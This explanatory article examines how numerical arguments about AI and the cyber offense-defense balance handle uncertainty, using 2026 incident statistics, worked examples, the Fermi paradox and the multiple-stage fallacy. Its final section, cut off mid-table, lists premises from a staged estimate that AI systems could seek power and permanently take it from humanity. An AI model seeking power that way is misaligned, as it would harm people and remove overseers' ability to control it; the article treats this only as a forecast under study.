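# Quantitative arguments about AI and the offense-defense balance under deep uncertainty

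## What it means to say that AI favors attackers or defenders

The offense-defense balance compares how hard or costly it is to attack with how hard or costly it is to defend. Scholars of war developed the idea in the 1970s, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Artificial intelligence has given it new importance because a model that can find a flaw in a program can help either an attacker or a defender. Officials, security companies and researchers now use numbers to argue about which side gains more, most often in cyberattacks. Many of these arguments rest on a single figure, calculated by multiplying a few best guesses. How useful such a figure is depends largely on how the people who produced it handled what they did not know.

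### The dispute in late 2026

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his reasoning. An attack either works or fails, and automated tools do well when success is that easy to recognize. Defense often has no clear success state, since a quiet week may mean that the defenses held or that nobody noticed the intruder. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the kind of outage they are trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. Martin also reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

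Six weeks later, the NCSC's annual review appeared to take the opposite view. It said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own the systems under attack and can monitor and change them, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). It added that defenders would have to invest to realize this advantage. The two statements are compatible if Chismon's is about the present and the review's is about what defenders could achieve, but quoting only one of them will mislead readers.

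On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency stressed that attackers were exploiting known kinds of weakness, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. A week later, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it warned of a step up in capability after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built.

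Incident counts for the year show differing trends. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) collects several longer series. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) counts published reports of attacks in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected the use of AI.

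| What the series counts | Period | Change | Main gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches and incidents at 16 firms | October 2026 | Most firms up, many by 30% to 100%; two flat | Firms chose different comparison periods | Claims Journal |
| Organizations that criminals listed on ransomware leak sites | January to September 2026 | Up about 40% on a year earlier | Generally omits victims who paid | Stevenson |
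| Attempted attacks per organization per week | October 2026 | Up 32% on a year earlier | Many are automated scans | Stevenson |
| Breach reports that US authorities published | January to June 2026 | Down 16% on a year earlier | Only 21 states publish them | Stevenson |
| Published reports of AI-assisted attacks | To 17 November 2026 | 177, against 80 in all of 2025 | Omits attacks nobody wrote up | *AI Hacking Incidents* |

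The sources disagree partly because they cover different periods and count different things. The falling series stops in June, so it cannot contradict a surge that began in September. Rapid7, one of the firms in the Reuters survey, recorded 41% more incidents than in October 2025 but no increase in severe ones. Requests for help are also a poor measure because a victim turned away by one overloaded firm will probably call another, and each firm may log the call. The evidence for a real rise in the autumn is still fairly strong, since it comes from many firms and from a government agency that had earlier seen no rise, but it does not show how much of the rise AI caused.

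### From armies to networks

The best-known formulation of the offense-defense balance comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis expressed this in money by asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. He also asked whether, given existing forces, it is better to strike or to wait. In his view, technology and geography largely determine the answers. They mattered to him because a state that believes offense has the advantage has reason to strike first, even if it only wants to be safe.

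He considered separately whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. In computer security, telling them apart is often impossible. For example, the attack software behind the NCSC's November warning began as a tool for testing one's own defenses.

Long before today's AI, William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, argued in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace because the internet's designers put openness and easy growth ahead of security. Someone who says in 2026 that AI favors attackers could therefore mean that attackers are ahead, or that AI has shifted the balance toward them, regardless of who was ahead before. In both cases, the answer can differ depending on whether the balance is measured in money, time or damage.

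Claims that AI shifts the balance need two further terms. Uplift is the change in what an attacker achieves with AI, compared with the same attacker without it. The baseline is the level of attacks, success or harm without AI, from which uplift is measured. If a criminal group breaks into 4 of every 100 companies it tries without AI and 6 with it, its uplift is 2 companies per 100, or a factor of 1.5. If the companies then use AI to repair their own flaws, the group might break into only 2 per 100 without AI and 3 with it. Its uplift is still a factor of 1.5, but it breaks into fewer companies than it did before either side had AI. So an accurate measurement of uplift may not be enough to tell which side AI favors.

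Baselines are easy to set too low because people forget how much criminals had already automated. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that spread between networks in 2017 without human direction or AI. Anyone who treats all fast, automatic attacks as the work of AI will credit it with things that happened years earlier. The 177 reports for 2026 have a similar limit, because they are cases in which attackers probably used AI, and some of those attackers would have succeeded anyway.

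### Point estimates, distributions and two kinds of uncertainty

A small invented example covers most of the statistics that such arguments need. A company wants to know what its next serious break-in will cost. Its analysts write down 20 outcomes that they consider equally probable, in thousands of dollars:

10, 20, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100, 100, 110, 150, 150, 200, 250, 300, 500, 800, 5,000.

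The list is a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value. A point estimate is a single number that stands in for the whole list, such as the median or the mean. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, here $100,000, and it represents a middling break-in. The mean is the sum of the values weighted by their probabilities, here $400,000, which is what an insurer would have to collect per break-in to cover its payments over many of them. Both are valid, but they differ by a factor of four, and 17 of the 20 outcomes fall below the mean. A report that gives "the expected cost" without saying whether it means the median or the mean therefore omits something important.

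A 90% interval is a range meant to contain the true value with 90% probability, with 5% left on each side. Each outcome has a 5% probability, so the analysts drop the lowest and highest and get $20,000 to $800,000. A reader learns far more from this interval than from either point estimate, but it leaves out the $5 million disaster, which accounts for five eighths of the mean. Distributions with a long tail of rare, very large values are common in security, and even a correctly calculated interval can leave out most of their expected damage.

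Uncertainty about a number can have two origins. Suppose a company faces 500 separate break-in attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success. It should expect 10 break-ins a year, but the number will vary by chance, falling between 5 and 15 in slightly more than nine years out of ten. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, and more research will not remove it.

In practice the company doesn't know that the probability is 2%. If it knows only that the probability is between 0.5% and 5%, the expected number of break-ins could be from 2.5 to 25. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and better evidence can reduce it. Uncertainty about how many computers WannaCry reached is purely epistemic, because the attack is over and no chance remains in it, yet MalwareTech's estimate runs from roughly 3 million to 16 million. In arguments about AI and security, lack of knowledge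 usually matters much more than chance. An analyst who reports only the range of 5 to 15 that chance produces will therefore look far more certain than the evidence allows.

### When nobody can defend the probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to assign to its main variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. This definition comes from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a book on very long-term planning by the RAND Corporation researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), edited by Warren Walker, Vincent Marchau and others, builds on that definition and sets out a scale from complete certainty to total ignorance. Near the certain end, a single forecast with a margin of error is enough. Farther along,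 analysts can assign probabilities to several futures. Uncertainty becomes deep when they can list many plausible futures but cannot say how probable each one is, or when they know only that they do not know.

Some statisticians reject the category of deep uncertainty. In the tradition of Leonard Savage, they argue that you can always find a person's probability by asking which bets they would accept, so no uncertainty lies beyond probability. This is hard to refute as a point about one person's bets. It helps less when ten competent people give ten very different probabilities and the conclusion depends on whom the analyst asked, which is worth knowing before spending money based on that conclusion.

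AI and computer security meet all parts of the RAND definition, beginning with the model. Suppose AI makes software flaws twice as easy to find. If programs contain a limited number of flaws and owners repair each one promptly, the extra searching depletes them and defenders gain in the end. If developers write flawed code faster than anyone repairs it, or owners don't install the repairs, attackers gain. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, pointed out that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, a figure consistent with both models.

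The probabilities are no firmer, for reasons particular to this field:

- Systems change within months. A statement about observed attacks that was accurate in September was out of date by late November, and most annual statistics take longer than that to appear.
- Opponents adapt. The NCSC found the new attack tools noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that later ones might be built for stealth. A success rate from today's attacks describes a contest that both sides are trying to change.
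- Many attacks and most successful defenses go unseen. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Nobody should read this as an 80% success rate, since an attempt that fails at the first locked door seldom reaches a government's list.

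Even large, well-known incidents can be hard to measure. Stevenson reports that attackers who breached the education platform Canvas in April 2026 claimed 275 million records, while public filings confirmed about 18,400 people affected. It is also hard to decide how much each outcome matters. In Rapid7's October data, the number of intrusions rose sharply but the number of severe ones did not rise, so whether things got worse depends on which of the two one cares about.

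### What a rigorous argument has to supply

Quantitative arguments are still possible, but they have to meet a higher standard, as the claim "AI has increased break-ins by 60%" can illustrate.

The claim needs to define the quantity it is about, including which organizations and period it covers, what counts as a break-in, and the baseline for comparison. It also needs a model that states how this quantity depends on others. A very simple one is enough here: recorded break-ins equal actual break-ins multiplied by the share that somebody detects. Each input needs a range, including the detection share, which is easy to overlook. LevelBlue, another firm in the Reuters survey, logged 60% more incidents in October than a year before. If defenders detected 50% of break-ins in 2025 and 80% in 2026, records would rise by 60% with no change in actual break-ins. Such a large improvement within a year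 is hard to believe. A rise from 50% to 60% is more plausible, and would mean that actual break-ins rose by 33%. Some improvement in detection is likely because noisy attack tools are easier to notice.

Varying the detection share in this way tests an assumption, and a rigorous argument requires testing every assumption that could overturn its conclusion. The increase remains under any modest change in detection, but its size changes. So far, nothing supports attributing the increase to AI, because the model contains no estimate of what attackers would have done without it.

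Finally, it must be possible to show that the result is wrong. In November, Horne spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". The warning may have been sensible, but a winter without such a rise would not contradict it, because Horne said only that a rise was possible. A forecaster could instead give an 80% probability that a named count will exceed a stated level by June 2027. One miss would not refute that forecast either, because 80% forecasts should fail one time in five. But ten misses in twenty such forecasts would be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high, provided the forecasts did not all depend on the same event.

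## Choosing the quantity to estimate

Whether AI favors offense depends on what we measure. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into the companies of one region. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the average breach costs its victim $1 million, so the companies suffer 10 breaches and lose $10 million. Then both sides adopt AI. Attempts triple and the success rate doubles to 2%, so breaches rise sixfold, to 60. But the companies also recover much faster, and the average loss per breach falls by 90%, to $100,000. Their total losses therefore fall by 40%, to $6 million.

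A police force that counts breaches would conclude that AI has greatly helped attackers, while an insurer that pays for the losses would conclude the opposite. More data would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on every fact.

### Five measures of one invented case

Comparing the main measures requires a few more invented numbers. Each attempt costs the criminals $2,000 before AI and $500 after. They collect 30% of each victim's loss as ransom. The companies raise their yearly defense spending from $5 million to $8 million to pay for the faster recovery.

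| Measure | Formula | Before AI | After AI | Moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio | Attackers' cost per successful breach ÷ defense spending | 0.04 | 0.003 | Offense |
| Value minus cost, for each side | Attackers' takings − their costs, compared with the value defenders keep − their costs | Attackers gain $1 million | Attackers gain $0.3 million; defenders are $1 million better off | Defense |
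| Success rate | Breaches ÷ attempts | 1% | 2% | Offense |
| Number of breaches | Attempts × success rate | 10 | 60 | Offense |
| Expected annual loss, with defense spending | Attempts × success rate × loss per breach + defense spending | $15 million | $14 million | Defense |

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) defines the balance for conventional war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio of 3 means the attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender, so a high number favors defense. Writers on computer security use the cost of a successful attack instead of the cost of taking territory. Some also invert the ratio. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019) puts the defender's spending on top, so a high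 number favors offense. Anyone comparing ratios from two sources therefore needs to check first which side's spending is on top.

Deciding which costs belong in the ratio is harder. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, was an American and Israeli attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Two estimates of its cost ratio differ on whether the attack or the defense cost more. In a master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, Malone (2012) put the attack at $4.7 million and the defense at $34.3 million. The attack figure is mostly four years of salaries for a team of ten, plus 25% for secrecy. For the defense, Malone averaged three rough guesses at Iran's yearly nuclear budget and assumed that Iran spent the same share on security as an American nuclear agency.

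The security scholar Rebecca Slayton reached the opposite result. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) writes that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions. The two estimates roughly agree about the defense. They disagree about the attack largely because Slayton counted intelligence gathering, which she considers the attack's main expense. Her figure is more believable, since nobody could have sabotaged the centrifuges without detailed knowledge of how the plant ran them, and little of that knowledge was on computers.

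Malone's figures for the 2007 attacks that knocked Estonian websites offline have a different weakness. The attackers spent about $72,000 and the defenders $30.5 million, 424 times as much. But the $30.5 million is what the government and five companies spent on all their computer security in a year, which also protected them from many other attackers. Estimates of attackers' costs are no more reliable. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites estimates that span six orders of magnitude.

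Comparing costs alone can also mislead, because it leaves out how much each side values the outcome. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton 2017) therefore compares the net benefit of offense (its benefit less its cost) with that of defense. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on Stuxnet or on stopping it. The worm set the program back by less than three months. At $10 billion a year, that delay could be worth up to $2.5 billion, several times what the attack cost. So an attack may still be worth making when the cost ratio favors defense. The drawback of Slayton's measure is that benefits are subjective, and analysts usually have to infer them from what governments are willing to give up.

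A success rate looks more objective, but hardly anyone has the count of failures needed to calculate it. In 2015 Slayton asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's cyber defense exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took. The organizers had never counted, because recording each attempt would have distracted the attackers.

The result can also depend on how success is defined. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. The difference between their defensive and offensive success rates was no longer statistically significant when a defense counted only if it also kept the service running. Under this stricter definition, we can't conclude from the results that either side had an advantage or that the two were equal.

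Breaches are easier to count than attempts, but counting them gives a stolen password the same weight as an attack that closes a hospital. A count alone also can't show what AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI's exact effect on the frequency of attacks is unknown.

Expected annual loss comes closest to what defenders care about. It is a mean, so rare disasters get their full weight. It has to include defense spending, because a company can always reduce its losses by paying more for protection. In the invented case, losses fall by 40%, but the companies come out ahead only because faster recovery costs them $3 million a year. If it cost more than $4 million, they would have been better off before AI. This measure needs the most inputs, and all of them are uncertain. It also leaves out the attackers' finances, which affect future attacks. Criminals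 whose yearly profit has dropped from $1 million to $300,000 may not go on making 3,000 attempts.

### Why the balance can reverse as both sides invest more

Each of these measures gives a number for one level of investment by each side. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this number can move toward offense and then back toward defense as both sides invest more, even if they always invest equally. In their simplest example, a wall along half a border gives little protection because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending completes the wall and far more than doubles the protection.

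Their model of software flaws works in the same way. A program contains N flaws that nobody knows about. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D. The two sides search independently, no new flaws appear, and defenders repair everything they find. For any flaw that the attackers have found, the probability that the defenders have found it too is D/N. On average the attackers are therefore left with

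A × (1 − D/N)

usable flaws. Now let both sides find the same number in a program with 100 flaws. If each finds 10, the attackers keep 9. If each finds 20, they keep 16, and at 50 they keep 25. After that the number falls, to 16 when each side finds 80 and to zero when each finds all 100. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives attackers more to use. Later the defenders have found so many that most of the attackers' discoveries are worthless.

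The ratio of attackers' costs to defenders' costs also changes direction, falling and then rising as defenders find more flaws. To end up with one usable flaw, attackers must find about 1.1 flaws if the defenders have found 10, 2 if they have found 50, and 10 if they have found 90. If every discovery costs the same, the ratios are 0.11, 0.04 and 0.11. An analyst who measured a ratio of 0.11 could not tell whether further investment would help the attackers or the defenders.

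In this model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated discovery, all else equal, to help attackers at first and defenders eventually. The eventual shift toward defenders is larger if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws.

The assumption about repairs matters a great deal, however. Lohn points out that installing a patch has historically taken much longer than writing one. If owners install only half of the repairs, the attackers' stock of usable flaws keeps rising until it reaches 50, when both sides have found every flaw.

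Not every kind of attack shifts from favoring the attacker to favoring the defender as both sides invest more. For missiles fired at a ship, Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the defender could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path, since the interceptors would interfere with one another. If some paths stay open, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits.

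### Baselines, relative changes and whose losses count

The choice of baseline can change an estimate of uplift as much as the choice of measure. The criminal group in the earlier example breaks into 4 of every 100 companies without AI and 6 with the newest model. Suppose it would break into 5 with last year's best model and 5.5 with free tools that anyone can download today. The newest model then raises the group's success rate by 50% compared with no AI, by 20% compared with last year's best model, and by 9% compared with the free tools.

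All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 50% measures what AI as a whole has done for this group, and the 20% measures a year's progress. A developer deciding whether to release the newest model needs the 9%, because the criminals will have the free tools whatever the developer decides. But these small increases can compound into a large one that nobody chose. If eight successive releases each add 9% to what was already available, the success rate roughly doubles, even though each release looked nearly harmless.

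Relative changes can make small increases look large when the baseline is low. If AI raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% and experts' rate from 20% to 25%, the novices' rate grows by a factor of 5 and the experts' by only 1.25. Yet for every 1,000 attempts each group makes, novices gain 4 breaches and experts gain 50. Which group adds more breaches in total depends on how many attempts each makes, so readers can infer little about harm from a factor reported without the baseline and the number of attempts.

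A total does not show who bears the harm. In the invented case, suppose small firms suffered 2 of the original 10 breaches and lost $2 million. After AI, they suffer 12 of the 60. Because they cannot afford the best recovery systems, their average loss falls only to $300,000, for a total of $3.6 million. Large firms lose the other $2.4 million. The region's losses still fall by 40%, even though small firms' losses rise by 80%. Some losses also do not appear in the companies' accounts. Restoring a system quickly, for example, does not help customers whose medical records thieves have already copied.

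### Arguments about AI that point in different directions

Much of the debate consists of general arguments rather than estimates. Lohn collected nine standard arguments that cyberspace favors defense and nine that it favors offense, and considered how AI at various levels of ability would change each. The results, which he presents as preliminary, include effects in both directions, often within the same argument, and he draws no overall conclusion.

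Many of his points are easier to compare when sorted by the part of the expected annual loss they affect. AI agents that don't tire or give up would increase the number of attempts, though each failed attempt also gives defenders a chance to trace the attacker. Expert-level AI could lower the success rate by configuring a small company's defenses to the standard of a large bank's. It could raise the loss per breach if companies remove the manual controls they would need when the automatic ones fail. It could make constant monitoring affordable for organizations that now lack it, but also produce much more code for them to protect. Counting the arguments on each side doesn't show whether the expected loss would rise or fall, since one large effect on the loss per breach can outweigh several small effects on the success rate.

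The formula leaves out some effects. Preparing a serious intrusion can take months, which limits its use in a sudden war. Lohn argues that attackers would gain strategically if AI cut the preparation time to days, even if it sped up defense by more, because a cyberattack could then accompany an invasion planned at short notice. High defense spending is also ambiguous evidence, because although people often cite it as proof that offense has the advantage, it may also be why attackers find it hard to do serious damage.

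Scores on AI tests cannot settle this either, because offense and defense need not lie on the same scale of performance, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. One AI model may be slightly better at finding flaws and another at writing patches or spotting intruders, and the outcome depends on how the two abilities interact. Models of harm that include only attackers' use of AI leave out the defenders' side of that interaction.

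### Whether there is a balance to measure

Several scholars doubt that a single offense-defense balance exists. Slayton argues that the concept makes sense only for specific operations with specific goals between specific adversaries. Lohn thinks a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Slayton's work, Valeriano (2017) goes further and calls the framework itself problematic, partly because empirical tests have gone against it.

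An essay from The Course Correct uses three imaginary countries to show that the ratio of attacker to defender spending can vary even when no one has invented a new weapon. One country must spend three times as much as its neighbor to seize half the neighbor's territory, but only the same amount to seize all of it, because the neighbor cannot defend everywhere at once. Against another country, it needs to spend only half as much as the defender. If the first neighbor attacks instead, it needs to spend only a sixth as much as the defender.

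The essay leaves open how to combine such ratios. The choice can reverse the conclusion, and no observation could show which kind of average is right. In the essay's example, one conflict has a ratio of 3, which favors defense, and another has a ratio of 0.02, which strongly favors offense. The system favors offense if we use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 0.24, but defense if we use their ordinary average, which is 1.51.

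This objection succeeds against sweeping claims but not against narrower ones. For example, one could ask how many of a country's hospitals will lose a day of surgery to ransomware in 2027 if criminals have a certain new model, and how many will if criminals have only today's free tools, assuming that hospitals install security updates as fast as they do now. Because this question specifies the harm, the victims, the period, the baseline and the defenders' behavior, it has an answer, though that answer may be very uncertain.

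Researchers disagree about how precise such answers can be. Valeriano thinks good databases are possible because so many breaches become public. Slayton replies that many do not, and that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost. Her own laborious study of one famous attack produced only order-of-magnitude estimates. Slayton's argument about precision is stronger, but rough estimates can be enough. If attackers spent hundreds of millions and defenders tens of millions, an error of a factor of two on either side would not change which spent more, though it would make a claimed 20% shift in the balance meaningless.

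## What goes wrong when single best guesses are multiplied

Once analysts have settled on a measure and a baseline, they usually break the quantity into factors, guess each one, and multiply. The following example is invented, but many real calculations have the same form. An analyst wants to know how AI has changed the yearly harm from cyberattacks in one country, compared with the same year without AI, and makes five best guesses:

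- Attack volume: attackers make 2 times as many attempts.
- Success: each attempt is 1.5 times as likely to succeed against unchanged defenses.
- Harm: a successful attack does as much damage as before, a factor of 1.0.
- Detection: defenders catch more intrusions in time, which divides total harm by 1.6.
- Patching: defenders repair flaws faster, which divides it by a further 1.3.

(2 × 1.5 × 1.0) ÷ (1.6 × 1.3) = 1.44

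The analyst reports that harm is 44% higher and that AI favors offense. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows any of these five numbers to within a few percent, and a reader can't tell from the 1.44 how much that uncertainty matters.

### How the uncertainty adds up

Suppose the analyst would put a 90% interval from half to twice the best guess around each factor. Attack volume could then be anywhere from 1 to 4, and patching from 0.65 to 2.6. A lognormal distribution suits judgments of this kind. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell curve, so it can never be negative, and it is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The best guess here is the median. Suppose also that the factors are independent, so that learning the true value of one would tell the analyst nothing about the others. (Real factors are often correlated, which can widen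 or narrow the result.)

Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and division into subtraction, so the logarithm of the result is the sum of three logarithms minus two others. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how spread out each logarithm is. When we add or subtract independent quantities, their variances add, so dividing by an uncertain number makes the result less certain, just as multiplying does.

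A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so each factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.693 ÷ 1.645 = 0.421 and a variance of 0.178. The five variances add up to 0.888, so the logarithm of the result has a standard deviation of √0.888 = 0.942. Moving 1.645 standard deviations from the middle means multiplying or dividing the result by 4.7. The 90% interval for the result therefore runs from 1.44 ÷ 4.7 = 0.31 to 1.44 × 4.7 = 6.8.

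A result below 1 would mean that AI had reduced harm. On a log scale, 1 lies 0.39 standard deviations below the median of 1.44, and a bell curve has 35% of its probability below that point. The analyst who reported that AI favors offense should have said that the odds of this were roughly two to one.

The median is still 1.44, but a few very large values raise the mean. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by *e* to the power of half the variance of its logarithm, here 1.44 × 1.56, or about 2.2. Entering each factor's mean instead of its median gives only 1.58, because using one value per factor leaves out the cases where detection is worse than expected and dividing by a small number makes the result much larger.

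Adding factors makes the result less certain. In the table, the best estimate stays at 1.44 and every factor has the same half-to-twice interval.

| Independent factors | 90% interval | Mean | Chance of a result below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 to 2.9 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.54 to 3.8 | 1.7 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.31 to 6.8 | 2.2 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.16 to 12.9 | 3.5 | 39% |

The interval grows more slowly than the range between the combined extremes because independent errors partly cancel. Combining the five most pessimistic values gives 46, and combining the five most optimistic gives 0.045. That range is far too wide for a 90% interval, since the chance that all five factors lie beyond their pessimistic ends is about 3 in 10 million.

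Splitting a factor in two makes the result more certain if the analyst knows much more about each part than about the whole. If each part is as much of a guess as the original factor, the split makes the result less certain.

### Small errors in long chains

Many arguments about cyberattacks multiply probabilities, because an intruder usually has to complete several steps. If an attack takes ten steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each, the attack succeeds 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time. Few experts could confidently say which number is right for a given step, yet the five-point difference changes the attack's chance of success by a factor of 1.7.

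The effect is this large because the estimator guesses slightly low at every step, and these errors compound over a long chain. If errors of the same size were equally likely to be high or low, independently at each step, they would mostly cancel, and the final answer would typically be off by a factor of about 1.2.

### The Fermi paradox

The best-known demonstration of what point estimates can hide comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilizations, yet nobody has found any. Researchers often quantify this expectation with the Drake equation, which estimates N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, by multiplying seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars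 with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the fraction of those on which life appears, the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, the fraction of intelligent civilizations that are detectable, and the number of years they remain so.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the paradox comes from multiplying single guesses for uncertain factors. In their toy example, the probability of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability that it has none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing every factor at random from its range many times, and the galaxy was empty in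 21% of cases.

Both versions have a mean of 100 civilizations, but in the simulation a minority of crowded galaxies accounts for most of it, and the median is only about 9. So a point estimate can equal the true mean and still be useless for judging how likely a galaxy is to be empty.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues replaced the point estimates in two ways. They first recombined the published guesses for each factor at random. Of the original published estimates of N, 64% were above 100, which would make an empty galaxy practically impossible, but the recombined estimates gave a 30% chance that N is below 1. They then used ranges based on their own reading of the science, such as 100 to 10 billion years for how long a civilization stays detectable. For the rate at which life begins, they chose a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The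 mean of N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and the chance that N is below 1 rose to 52%. On these numbers, finding nobody should not surprise us and needs no special explanation, such as every civilization destroying itself.

The 52% depends heavily on that enormous range for the origin of life. If we instead use the range that Sandberg and colleagues chose for the evolution of intelligence, 0.001 to 1, and keep their other ranges, the median rises to 100 and the chance that N is below 1 falls to about 26%. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, also found that the prior probability of life's origin has the strongest influence on the final answer. The case against point estimates still holds, because 26% is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁴. But we can't learn how common life is from the simulation, since its output largely reflects the input ranges.

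A newer model gives some independent support to the claim that silence is unsurprising. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) simulated life advancing and dying out on nearby planets, accounting for how far signals can travel and how briefly humans have been listening. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability that Earth would have received a signal by now was below 0.42, and below 0.06 if life elsewhere takes about as long to advance as it did on Earth.

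### The multiple-stage fallacy

Point estimates made a crowded galaxy look almost certain in the Fermi paradox, but a chain of guesses can also make an event look almost impossible. In the short text *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, describes how someone can list many stages that an event must pass through, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them to get a tiny number.

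His main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages, with about a 50% chance at each. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, whereas a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages implied 25%.

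Trump went on to win the nomination, but one surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, and Yudkowsky grants that a low initial probability may have been reasonable. He objects mainly to the probabilities for the later stages. Each should be conditional on the candidate having passed every earlier stage, because a candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed.

Suppose a hypothetical candidate must pass six stages. There is a 10% chance that he is strong and passes each stage with probability 90%, and a 90% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 45%. Before any results are known, his chance of passing any one stage is 49.5%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.5%. His actual chance of passing all six is 6%, about four times as high. If he passes the first four, his chance of passing the last two is 59%.

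Yudkowsky describes two other errors. People forget that an event may happen without going through all the listed stages. They also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look less likely by listing more stages. Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse. The market's 74% required something like a 90% chance at one of Trump's remaining stages and 80% at the other, and those estimates would have sounded rash without a market to support them.

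Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this style of reasoning. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, disagreed. Yudkowsky had attacked Kaufman's estimate of the chance that future technology will revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional and saw no other significant route to revival. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. His first version had also contained so many categories of "other" problems that these alone added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he defended the method because people routinely use it to predict what share of potential customers will complete a series of steps, and do much better than when they guess the total directly. In a Facebook discussion of Kaufman's post, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgement Project recalled that its top forecasters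 used the method all the time.

Kaufman is right that multiplying conditional probabilities is not itself a fallacy, since it is a basic rule of probability. His example is less reassuring, though, because a business can count how many customers drop out at each step. Nobody can make such a count for an event that has never happened, such as a new kind of cyberattack, so for such events the errors Yudkowsky describes are hard to detect.

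### Carlsmith's staged estimate

The most detailed dispute over the fallacy concerns a forecast about AI. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

| Premise | Probability |
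|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become feasible | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
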